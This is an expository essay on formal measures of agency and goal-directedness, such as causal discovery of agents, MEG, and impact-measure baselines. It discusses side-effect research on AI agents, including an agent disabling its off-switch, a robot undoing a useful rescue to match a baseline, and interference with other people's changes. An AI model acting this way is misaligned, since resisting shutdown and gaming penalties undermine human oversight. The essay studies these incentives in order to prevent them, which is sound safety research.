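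The procedure can also find that there are no agents. If one variable affects a second and the second affects a third, but no mechanism responds to any other, there are no terminal arrows and so no decisions.

For the boat, the procedure requires two kinds of change. Reversing the linkage tests whether the pilot responds to what the wheel does, and moving her destination from the left channel to the right one tests whether she steers to reach it. A pilot who wants to reach the destination should adapt to both changes.

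### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right decisions, goals and agents under certain assumptions. Each agent must maximise expected utility in every situation the experimenters create and must always break ties the same way. The experimenters must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like. If these assumptions fail, the procedure may still find the real decisions, but it can also report decisions that don't exist.

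A failure to respond is weak evidence against agency unless the change was large enough to alter which action is best. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time and the experimenter lowers this to 60%, even a perfectly rational mouse should keep going right. The experimenter has to lower the probability below 50% to make going left the better choice.

The procedure can also count two agents as one. In one example, a robot helps a human and has to infer her preferences from what she does. The procedure identifies their decisions correctly but assigns them all to a single agent, because the robot and the human want the same outcome.

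The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose one agent's decision affects only a second agent's utility, and the second agent's decision affects the first agent's utility. The first agent could gain by making the second respond to its policy, but the assumptions rule out this kind of strategy. The procedure therefore labels the first agent's decision as chance.

The labels also depend on which variables we include in the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. If we include the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we keep the blueprint but leave out accuracy, the thermometer becomes the goal. Similarly, if our model of the boat ends at the fork, we will label the channel as the pilot's goal, even if she cares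 only about the harbour beyond it.

Kenton and colleagues accept this, and describe a choice of variables as a frame for modelling the system. All three labellings of the thermometer are reasonable descriptions of what its designer did. But this means we can't use the procedure to determine which physical object is the agent independently of the model.

### Trying to influence something

The test also separates having an effect from trying to have it. Suppose a recommender system chooses what to show people to maximize predicted clicks. It predicts clicks using a model of each person's opinions before they see the content. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system has no incentive to change people's opinions, because its predictions don't use the opinions people hold afterwards.

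Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model comes from. If developers built the model from data on past clicks, it reflects how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If content then began to influence people differently, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's recommendations. Because the system adapts to how its recommendations affect opinions, it counts as influencing those opinions in a goal-directed way.

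If the way the developers built the model hadn't depended on those reactions, the system might change opinions just as much, but only as a side effect. The difference from inaction would be the same in both cases, but measuring responsiveness would distinguish them. This helps anyone who wants to know whether an influence will persist when circumstances change, because a system that adapts can find another way to produce the effect, while a side effect may disappear.

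### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

A thermostat seems to pursue a goal, but it fails the test because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it keeps switching the cooler on in a cold room and makes the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

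They draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. The training process passes the test because training in a different environment would generally produce a different policy. The resulting policy usually fails because, once trained, it doesn't change when its actions have different effects.

Critics object that this is not what most people mean by an agent. An agent is normally a physical thing that one can point to, and a thermostat combined with its design history is an odd kind of thing. Including a thing's history could also make far too many things count as agents. A human spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so the reflex and evolution together would count as an agent. The rock in the pipe would count too if a plumber had chosen it for its size.

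The defence is that the reflex and the thermostat owe their apparent purpose to something else, and a good account of agency should identify that source. This seems to explain why a thermostat looks purposeful, but it's less helpful for predicting what a finished system will do. Once the thermostat is installed and its designer has left, it will still cool the room, even though she would once have built it differently.

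We could reserve the term for systems that adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them. Even then, it isn't always clear what counts as a change of policy. Suppose a pilot has a fixed instruction to turn the wheel the other way if a red light is on, and the light comes on whenever the linkage is reversed. Her behaviour adapts, but the instruction stays the same. Her policy hasn't changed in a model that includes the light among her observations, but it has in one that leaves out the light and records only how she turns the wheel under each linkage.

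A trained language model raises the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues note in *Agency from a causal perspective* that people can teach such a model things in its prompt, the text it receives as input. Its behaviour can adapt to what the prompt says about the consequences of its actions while its parameters stay frozen. So a model with frozen parameters need not behave like a thermostat, and the only way to find out whether it does is to change the consequences of its actions and tell it about the change.

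### Influence as one part of agency

MacDermott and colleagues describe agency as involving freedom to choose between options, influence over what happens, and adaptation, which they consider the most important. Mr Jones can turn his sprinkler on or leave it off, and his choice affects how green the grass is. He waters it because this makes it green, and he probably wouldn't bother if he had a kind of grass that needed less water.

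In this analysis, the difference an action makes compared with inaction is a measure of influence. MacDermott and colleagues' suggested measures of influence include channel capacity (called empowerment when the channel runs from actions to outcomes) and power in Markov decision processes. An agent needs influence for its behaviour to be relevant, but influence alone doesn't show that the agent acts for a reason.

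Each component comes in degrees. A thermostat can choose only how much heat to ask for, while a person can choose among many movements and sentences. For adaptation, MacDermott and colleagues propose four separate measures:

- *Speed* is how quickly the agent adapts. A person who feels cold can put on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur.
- *Effectiveness* is how well it performs after adapting.
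- *Robustness* is the range of changes in its surroundings to which it adapts appropriately.
- *Retargetability* is the range of changes in its goal to which it adapts.

One measure of effectiveness is *regret*, which is how far an agent falls short of the best it could have done. When the linkage is reversed, a pilot who adapts reaches the left channel on 80% of trips and has no regret. The one who steers left out of habit reaches it on 10%, so her regret is 0.7. Measuring how quickly a pilot adapts would mean counting the trips before she changes direction.

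With coherence over time and self-preservation, these make eight dimensions. One system can rank above another on some dimensions and below it on others. According to MacDermott and colleagues, AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is more coherent than a human in pursuing its goal but has far fewer degrees of freedom. They leave open how to combine the dimensions into a single measure, so we can say that a person is more of an agent than a fish because the person is ahead overall, but we can't settle less one-sided comparisons.

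### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Another way to assign a degree is to measure how much a goal helps us predict what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), on Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

The difficulty is that a goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because we also need to know how competent the agent is. MEG therefore considers every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that the agent could attain, it finds the policy that attains this level while otherwise being as random as possible. This is the *maximum entropy policy*, and it avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its success. MEG then selects whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's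 actual choices and compares it with guessing at random:

MEG(π) = max over m of E_π[log m(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, m is one of the maximum entropy policies, d is the agent's choice, s is what it observes and n is the number of options. If there are several decisions, we add up the terms. For a single decision, the maximum entropy policies have the form

m(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

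where the sum is over all the options d′, U is the utility and β is a *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β increases, the best option becomes more likely.

In a simpler version of the mouse experiment, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse can see where it is, and there is no ice. Finding the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time, with β = log 2. Its average log probability for the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. The MEG is therefore 0.19, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

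Fitting β makes the score independent of the scale of the utilities. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the predicted probability that the mouse goes towards the cheese from 88% to 98%. MEG instead halves β when the utilities double, so the score stays the same.

The score also stays the same if we multiply the utilities by a negative number, so an agent that reliably does the worst thing for a goal scores as high as one that reliably does the best thing. If the pilot wants the left channel most and the right one least, but doesn't know that her wheel is wired backwards, she steers towards the channel she likes least and still scores the full log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. Her score would then be −1.58 bits, which seems to describe her success better, but not what she is trying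 to do.

The measure works best when the agent has to respond to something it observes. Suppose a flag shows pilots each morning whether the left or the right channel is open. A pilot who always steers towards the open channel scores 1.58 bits for the goal of entering it. A pilot who steers left every day scores only 0.08 bits. She scores above zero only because she never leaves the rudder alone, and leaving it alone is never the best way to reach an open side channel.

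### What the experiments measured

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff squares along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square further up than its move would take it. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering the cliff, and loses 1 for entering any other square.

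One experiment used an agent that followed a good policy but made some of its moves at random, and varied the share of random moves from 10% to 90%. Goal-directedness fell towards zero as this share rose. The same happened when the goal was not specified and a small neural network instead learned the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

In the other experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, but the goal region grew from one square to four. Goal-directedness with respect to the true goal fell as the task became easier, because with more ways to succeed, success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But goal-directedness stayed high when the network could be used to find other goals. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

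These small tests show that MEG behaves as its definition suggests, but not that it can find a real system's goal. In the second experiment, the goal that best predicted the agent's behavior was narrower than its true goal, because that behavior gave no evidence that the other squares would have done just as well.

MEG also depends on which outcomes we consider. If the outcomes include the agent's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, since we can say its goal was to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. If we leave out the outcome a system actually pursues, its score may be misleadingly low.

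One of their theorems helps experimenters choose when to measure an agent's effects, which is useful when a long horizon would make the experiment impractical. If an agent can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer variables, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. An agent with plans for next week will therefore show evidence of them in its effects on the world tomorrow.

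### Looking behind the behaviour

MEG measures how well a goal predicts choices in the situations that actually occur. If the linkage is never reversed and the destination never moves, a pilot who steers left out of habit gets the same 1.58 bits for the goal of entering the left channel as a pilot who wants to go there. Kenton and colleagues make the same objection to definitions based on compression, including Yudkowsky's message-length rule. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can look like an agent if we consider only what it does and not what it would have done in a different pipe.

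MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG has this weakness. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ, because those moves lead to different parts of the environment and so to different evidence. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests two remedies. One is to change the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, and check whether the supposed goal still predicts behaviour. The other is to look inside the system.

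If we could work out the algorithm a neural network has learned, we might be able to tell which outcomes it aims at, including ones we hadn't thought to measure, and predict how it would behave in untested situations. When MacDermott and colleagues published MEG in 2024, they considered this kind of research too immature to replace behavioural tests. As a compromise, they proposed applying MEG to goals defined over a network's internal states.

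We have the most reason to look inside a system when we can't run the relevant experiments. Nobody can try every possible linkage on a pilot, and some changes would be too dangerous to try. If we looked inside a thermostat, we would presumably find nothing that represents what the heater does. That would confirm that its designers did the adapting and that the thermostat can't adapt any further.

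But behavioural tests may reveal more about an agent's internal workings than they seem to. MacDermott and colleagues announce a result that adaptation requires an agent to have a causal model of its surroundings. If a pilot responds correctly to many different linkages, she must have information, in some form, about how the wheel affects the boat. On this view, adaptation is evidence of an internal model, although it doesn't show where that model is or how it works.

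### Whether there is an agent, and how much it matters

Someone who measures agency by difference can grant all this and reply that we can use responsiveness to tell whether there is an agent, but not how much depends on what the agent does. Suppose a pilot's tiny rudder raises the chance of entering the left channel from 10% to 11%. She will turn the wheel the other way if the linkage is reversed, just as a pilot with a full-sized rudder would, and the procedure in *Discovering Agents* gives both the same label.

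MEG gives both pilots the same score too, although it comes in degrees. What counts is how consistently an agent chooses the best option, not how much better that option is:

| Pilot | Total variation distance from inaction | MEG | Adapts to changed effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants the left channel and steers left | 0.7 | 1.58 bits | Yes |
| Steers left out of habit | 0.7 | 1.58 bits | No |
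| Wants the middle channel and leaves the rudder alone | 0 | 1.58 bits | Yes |
| Chooses among the three options at random | 0.47 | 0 bits | No |
| Wants the left channel and steers left with a tiny rudder | 0.01 | 1.58 bits | Yes |

Each MEG score is for the goal of entering the channel the pilot heads for, except the random pilot's score, which is 0 for every goal.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero when an agent can't affect the outcome. But the pilot keeps her full 1.58 bits as the rudder shrinks, and her score drops to zero only when the rudder has no effect at all. A tiny rudder can transmit almost no information about her choice, yet it doesn't lower her MEG. This also counts against a suggestion in *Agency from a causal perspective* that influence might set an upper limit on overall goal-directedness.

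Regret does reflect influence, because an agent can't lose more by choosing badly than its choices can change. With the tiny rudder, failing to adapt lowers the pilot's chance of reaching the left channel by at most one percentage point, compared with 70 points with the full-sized one. Measuring adaptation by regret would therefore take the size of the effect into account again, but it would require knowing what the agent wants.

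Someone deciding which of two systems to watch more closely may care more about the size of a system's effects than about whether it adapts. An unresponsive autopilot on an oil tanker is more of a concern than a responsive pilot in a toy boat. But we can measure responsiveness, unlike difference, without deciding which of the system's options counts as doing nothing, because we compare what the system does when its actions have one set of effects with what it does when they have another.

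## What counts as doing nothing

To measure the difference from inaction, we have to define inaction, and for the boat there are at least four options. We can compare the pilot's steering with a free rudder that nobody touches, a boat with no pilot aboard, a random choice among her three actions, or what she usually does. Suppose the owner keeps a boat at the dock when it has no pilot, and this pilot steers left on nine trips in ten and leaves the rudder alone on the other. The table gives the total variation distance from each baseline, with the KL divergence in brackets.

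| Baseline | Steers left | Leaves the rudder alone | Steers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands off the rudder | 0.7 (2.1 bits) | 0 (0 bits) | 0.7 (2.1 bits) |
| No pilot aboard | 1 (infinite) | 1 (infinite) | 1 (infinite) |
| Random choice among the three | 0.47 (0.66 bits) | 0.47 (0.66 bits) | 0.47 (0.66 bits) |
| Her usual behaviour | 0.07 (0.03 bits) | 0.63 (1.50 bits) | 0.7 (2.04 bits) |

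With no pilot aboard, the boat never reaches the fork, so every trip gets the maximum score whichever channel the boat takes. This baseline also depends on what other people would do if the pilot were absent. If the owner sent empty boats downriver with the wheel tied to the left, steering left would score 0 and leaving the rudder alone would score 0.7.

The random baseline gives all three options the same score, because each is equally far from their average. But the scores depend on how we list the options. If we count steering left with the left hand and steering left with the right hand separately, a random choice is more likely to lead to the left channel, and the score for steering left falls from 0.47 to 0.35. Scores under the hands-off baseline don't depend on how we list the options.

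If the baseline is the pilot's usual behaviour, her score measures how far she departs from habit. The more reliably she steers left, the closer her score for steering left gets to 0, even though most of those boats would have gone down the middle without her.

### When the baseline learns the action

A baseline of usual behaviour can also arise by itself, as it did in *From Prediction to Self*. The paper's measure, *agency gain*, compares the errors of two networks, only one of which receives the system's action. The system's surroundings are four wave-like signals with a little noise, and the action adds twice its value to one of them.

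If both networks predict as well as they can, the gap between their squared errors should be 2² = 4 times the variance of the action, because each unit of action moves the signal by 2. The network that doesn't receive the action still learns the average push, so it misses only how far each push differs from that average. An action that always equals 1 therefore produces no gap, even though it moves the signal by 2. An action that switches at random between 0.5 and −0.5 moves the signal by only 1 each time, but it produces a gap of 4 × 0.25 = 1.

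Evan Ye, the study's author, ran each way of choosing actions five times. When the system picked from several candidate actions, knowing the action removed 84% of the prediction error on average. For the two training methods that settled on a nearly constant action, the reductions were −5% and 0.4%, neither clearly different from zero. These two figures are corrected, because an earlier version of the paper had coding errors in both tests. When actions were purely random, knowing them removed 98.8% of the error, compared with 80.7% for the system's chosen actions later in training. The gap therefore measures how much the action varies in ways the baseline can't predict, not whether there is an action or how large its effect is.

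Ye also ran a test that comes closer to a comparison with doing nothing. The action still affected the signal, but the network that normally receives the action received a zero instead. Its error rose about 17-fold when the system chose varied actions, and about 140-fold in one of the cases with a constant action. Ye treats the second figure as an artefact, because a constant offset produces a large error whether or not the network has learned anything about causes. But the figure may be informative about the difference from inaction, because a constant push moves the signal far from where it would otherwise be, and a network that receives a zero will miss by roughly that distance. The test changes only the network's input, though, so it can't replace a run in which the system does nothing.

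### When the doing nothing begins

A pilot steers for a whole trip, not just once, so we also have to decide when she stops acting in the imagined comparison. Researchers have worked on this question most thoroughly for AI systems that should avoid side effects. Their approach is to reward a system for its task and subtract a penalty for changing its surroundings:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

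Here d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The designers want the difference to be small, while someone measuring agency only wants to know how large it is, but both need a baseline.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare three baselines:

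- *Starting state.* This is how things stood when the agent began. For the boat, it is the boat's position upstream.
- *Inaction.* This is how things would stand now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. It is where the boat would be if the pilot had never touched the rudder.
- *Stepwise inaction.* This is how things would stand if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action, but had acted as it did until then. It is where the boat would be if the pilot had only just let go.

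The starting-state baseline counts changes the agent didn't make, such as the movement of a clock's hands, as the agent's effects. An agent penalized for every change has a reason to prevent other people's changes as well as its own. Researchers call this *clinginess* or interference. If used to measure agency, the same baseline would count the distance a boat drifts down a river as an effect of its pilot, even if she were asleep.

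The inaction baseline avoids this but creates a different problem. Suppose a robot gets a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall and break. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. Its best plan may be to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then smash it. This is *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes its own useful effect to match the baseline. The baseline causes two related problems when we use it to measure agency. Adding up the difference at every step makes one rescue count for more the longer we watch, while measuring the difference only at the end makes a robot that rescued and then smashed the vase seem to have done nothing.

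Under stepwise inaction, each action counts once, when it happens. So smashing the rescued vase counts as a second change, while leaving it alone adds no penalty.

### Comparing what remains possible

These studies also had to choose d. The simplest candidate is how hard it would be to get from the current state back to the baseline state. But an agent can't get back whether it has broken one vase or a hundred, so it receives the maximum penalty either way. Total variation distance has the same weakness when we compare exact states.

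*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, instead compares everything that is still attainable from the two states. The reachability R(x; y) of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. It is 1 if the agent is already at y, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The deviation of the current state s from the baseline state s′ is the average loss of reachability over all states:

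d(s; s′) = average over y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

*Attainable utility preservation*, Turner and colleagues' method, replaces states with goals. For a set of reward functions R_i, let Q_i(s, a) be the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect under R_i if it takes action *a* in state *s*. The penalty, before scaling, is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|.

The measure counts gains as well as losses. Otherwise, a robot that expects someone to switch it off could disable the switch without penalty, because doing so lets it attain more of its goals than doing nothing would.

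Suppose the pilot's boat is in the left channel but would have drifted into the middle one if she had done nothing, and that the channels never rejoin. If we ignore time and count only the three channels as states, the middle channel was reachable from the baseline and no longer is, so relative reachability gives a deviation of 1/3. With one goal for each channel, the pilot has lost one goal and gained another, so the average change in attainable utility is 2/3. Empowerment doesn't change, because it reflects how many states she can reach, not which ones, and she can reach exactly one channel either way. Krakovna and colleagues make this point with a robot that replaces a dish of sushi with a vase, a swap that a penalty on lost empowerment could miss.

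Both methods therefore combine a measure of the agent's options with a comparison to inaction. This suits a designer who wants to keep options open, but it measures something slightly different from how much the agent has changed the outcome.

### What happened in the grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in tiny simulated worlds, each of which gave the agent an incentive for one kind of bad behaviour. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled performance so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

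In one world, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carried a dish to a hungry customer. The agent earned a reward for reaching a goal square, which took the same number of steps whether or not it pushed the dish off the belt. Without any penalty, it scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led it to remove the dish, and it scored 0. With either inaction baseline, it left the dish alone and scored close to 1.

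In another world, the belt carried a vase that would break at the end, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back. With stepwise inaction, the agent left the vase off the belt. A version of relative reachability that ignored time and counted only losses also passed with the inaction baseline. It did not penalize taking the vase off, since the agent could always put it back, so the agent had no penalty to offset.

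Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests of attainable utility preservation and varied the baseline:

| Test | What the agent should avoid | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Disabling its off-switch | Fail | Pass | Pass |
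| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The penalty used random goals that had nothing to do with crates or vases. The default was 30 goals, but Turner and colleagues found that as few as five could be enough. Breaking or blocking something apparently affects so many goals that even a small random sample includes some of them, at least in a world this small.

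These early experiments show that certain failures can happen, but they don't measure how often those failures would happen elsewhere. The agents also had a perfect model of what would follow if they did nothing. In the real world, predicting this is a large part of the difficulty.

### Doing nothing for how long

Stepwise inaction does not specify what the agent does after the step in which it does nothing. If the pilot lets go of the wheel for one second and then resumes steering, the boat will probably reach the same channel, but if she keeps her hands off it until the fork, the result changes on at least 70% of trips.

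Turner and colleagues give an example in which the measured effect is very different depending on whether doing nothing lasts one step or continues. An agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps, and the only goal in the penalty is to stay on. With the discount factor from their experiments, 0.996, disabling the switch at once and staying on forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step has a value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step, so the measured effect of disabling it at once is 1. If doing nothing meant continuing to do nothing, the agent would shut down and the effect would be 250.

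The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. We suppose that the agent does nothing for several more steps in both cases, then compare the results. This also captures delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some time after someone drops it from a tall building.

Rollouts don't solve every case. Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives an example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car accelerates along a straight road, then keeps its speed unless someone brakes, and further on a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts a collision, so the agent is penalized for it immediately, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for driving on, while braking counts as a change.

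If we measured agency by adding up these stepwise differences, a driver who accelerated and then braked would have two large effects on the pedestrian. The ordinary inaction baseline gives 0, because the pedestrian is as safe as if the car had never moved. Both figures are correct, but stepwise inaction measures the effect of a single action, while the ordinary baseline measures the combined effect of the whole series.

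The red light also shows that offsetting can be good, since braking undoes the agent's own acceleration. Likewise, a robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, but stepwise inaction gives it no reason to. *Low impact agency* accepts offsetting for short-term effects but warns against reversing old ones, because other people may have made decisions that rely on them. Vika prefers to keep the ordinary inaction baseline and use the task reward to protect useful effects, for example by rewarding the robot for as long as the vase is whole. Where this isn't feasible, she suggests restarting the baseline each time the agent earns a reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a baseline action, which someone must still choose, and extends it beyond attainable goals to other ways of scoring actions. Its main contribution is to adjust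 the weight of the penalty during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### When letting go is drastic

For a driver on a winding road, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel and crashing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot driver whose actions are compared with that outcome would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. *Low impact agency* describes the same problem for a self-driving car on a bend, and for any task where a sudden interruption does harm.

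The comparison gives odd results here as a measure of agency. If the outcome is whether the coffee spills, a clumsy driver who knocks it over scores 0, because letting go of the wheel would also have spilled it, and a careful driver scores 1. These scores aren't exactly wrong, since the careful driver does keep the coffee in the cup by keeping her hands on the wheel, just as someone keeps von Wright's door open by holding it. But if the outcome also includes the state of the car, both drivers score 1 because both avoid a crash, and the score no longer shows whether the coffee spilled.

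We could choose a milder baseline. If the baseline is a car that stays in the garage, the coffee does not spill, but the entire journey counts as a difference. If the baseline is a driver who only follows the road, the clumsy driver scores 1 for the coffee and the careful one 0. Krakovna and colleagues mention this option but note that it is hard to define without reference to the task. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy to serve as the default at each step.

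These milder baselines involve a judgement about what is normal. Vika insists that a baseline should describe what happens by default, not what *should* happen, because specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each new environment. Following the road is partly what happens by default and partly what should happen. An autopilot that has been holding a boat's course for an hour raises the same difficulty, since "doing nothing" could mean leaving it on or switching it off. We can use the system's physics to work out what would follow in either case, but not to decide which case should be the baseline. A score of 0.7 therefore means little unless we state the baseline it was measured against.

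### Forgetting the agent

To use any of these baselines, we must already know whose inaction to imagine. In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), Abram Demski argues that this is a problem for anyone using such a comparison to find agents. He makes this objection to Yudkowsky's optimisation power, but it also applies to the difference from inaction.

Demski's example, which he takes from Yudkowsky, is a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident that they will arrive. To measure how well the friend steers, we might compare the trip with one where the driver turns at random at every junction. But the visitor doesn't believe the friend is driving at random. Measured against the visitor's actual beliefs, arriving would score almost nothing, because the visitor expects to reach the airport whichever turns the friend takes.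 To construct the random driver, the visitor has to forget that the friend is an agent while remembering everything else about cars and streets. Demski suspects that an algorithm for this selective forgetting would need an "agency detector", because it would have to draw a boundary around what to forget.

With the boat, we can set the rudder by hand and see where the boat goes, without having to forget anything about the pilot. But someone must first tell us that the rudder is the thing to set, so part of the problem remains.

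One commenter replies that people do this kind of forgetting all the time, as when we judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski agrees, but doubts that there is a satisfying mathematical version that doesn't already require a way to detect agents. The commenter also suggests comparing what happened with an average over every possible course of events. The average would still include the agent, but the other possibilities would far outweigh its influence. We would no longer have to draw a boundary around the agent, but we would still have to choose a baseline by deciding how probable each course of events is.

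Demski proposes using the observer's honest beliefs as the baseline. Roughly, an observer sees someone as an agent pursuing a goal if, after learning what that person chose, she would make the same choice to achieve that goal. Suppose rocks block one of the side channels and only the pilot has seen the chart. An onlooker who wants to avoid the rocks and learns that the pilot is steering left would steer left too, so she regards the pilot as an agent who is avoiding rocks, without having to imagine the boat with no pilot.

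However, an onlooker with a better chart might not follow the pilot, and so wouldn't recognise her as an agent. Commenters raise the same worry about weak chess players and children. Demski answers that we can judge from more limited points of view, with less data or computing power, from which a child's choices would be worth copying. His proposal also only tells us whether something is an agent, with at best a partial ranking of agents, so it can't replace a measure of how much difference an agent makes.

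Even if the objection is right, we can still use the difference from inaction to check a proposed agent. Demski himself describes Yudkowsky's measure as an "after-the-fact sanity check". If someone claims that the pilot controls where the boat goes, we can ask her to leave the rudder alone on a hundred randomly chosen trips and compare the results. The claim came first and the test could refute it, as it would if the cable had snapped, so the check isn't circular. But a wrong claim can also pass. Someone who claims that the rudder is the agent can remove the rudder on a hundred trips, watch most of the boats drift down the middle, and report the same difference of 0.7.

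## Differences without agents, and agents without differences

Courts have long used a similar comparison to decide who caused an injury. Under the *but-for* test, someone's conduct caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without that conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) credits David Hume with the first explicit definition of this kind, in 1748, and David Lewis with the best-known theory, in 1973. In Lewis's theory, one event *causally depends* on another if the first would not have occurred without the second.

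This requirement is too strong when chance is involved. Suppose a bomb will explode if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes, and a dial sets how many are enough. Someone turns the dial so that far fewer clicks are needed, and the bomb explodes. She caused the explosion, although the bomb might have gone off anyway. Lewis therefore says that an event depends on a cause if the event would have been much less likely without it.

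If the cause is an action and its absence is inaction, the drop in chance is P(e | do(a)) − P(e | do(nothing)). This is Dahl's M, and the total variation distance is the largest such gap over all events e. The difference from inaction is therefore a probabilistic form of the but-for test. In a deterministic system, it is 1 if the outcome passes the test and 0 if it fails.

A failure to act can be a cause without making any difference compared with inaction. If a gardener doesn't water the plants and they die, Lewis could say that her neglect killed them, because he later allowed absences as causes. But the gardener did nothing, so her difference from inaction is 0 by definition. To see that the plants depended on her, we have to compare not watering them with watering them.

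### A bottle cap and a liver

Some things make a large difference without being agents. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan wanted to be able to tell from a program's source code whether it optimises anything. He considered a type of definition, including Yudkowsky's, under which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random.

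His counterexample, which he credits to Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill. Suppose a capped bottle keeps its water for a month 99% of the time and an open one 29% of the time. The cap then makes a difference of 0.7, the same as the pilot who steers left. But the cap is only a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

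One possible defence is that 0.7 is the cap's difference from *absence*, and that the cap has no difference from *inaction* because it has no options. This works only if we already know what the cap's options are. Somebody could list "screwed on" and "lying on the table" as its actions, and nothing in the formula would rule them out.

Filan has a different doubt about the example. Yudkowsky's message-length rule already excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is simpler than any description of a goal. Filan is uneasy about relying on this rule, since an optimiser with complicated flaws should still count as an optimiser even if its source code lets us predict everything it does.

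He therefore adds the example of his liver, which is much harder to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do to make him much richer. So his liver is close to the best possible one for his bank balance, but it surely doesn't optimise his bank balance. Switching the baseline from absence to inaction doesn't help, because a liver that does nothing is about as bad as no liver.

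Readers proposed several repairs. One suggested that a large difference shows only that a system is *downstream* of an optimiser, as the cap is downstream of its designer. Filan replied that this would make the earth's crust downstream of something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader noted that the liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health, so the liver is better described as a health optimiser. But if we always prefer the nearer effect, everything would count as optimising its own immediate physical effects. The same reader would prevent this by penalising complicated descriptions, but that again raises the question of whose language to use for the descriptions.

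*The ground of optimization* excludes the cap because the water has no tendency to move towards a smaller set of states. If a water molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. The essay counts a person earning money in an economy as an optimising system, but it rejects the question of whether the liver does the optimising, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. That may be right about optimisation, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much agency one part of the world has.

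Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, equipped with manufacturing arms and determined to stay on the bottle. In an ordinary kitchen, it would keep the water in about as well as a plastic cap. The two would behave differently only when somebody tried to remove them, which is the kind of change that tests of responsiveness are meant to detect. Filan would instead examine a system's internal workings. He calls gradient ascent an optimisation algorithm because he can see that each of its steps improves the objective a little. In a later review of his post, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had yet found a definition of this sort that avoids his counterexamples.

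### A Go player with a master behind him

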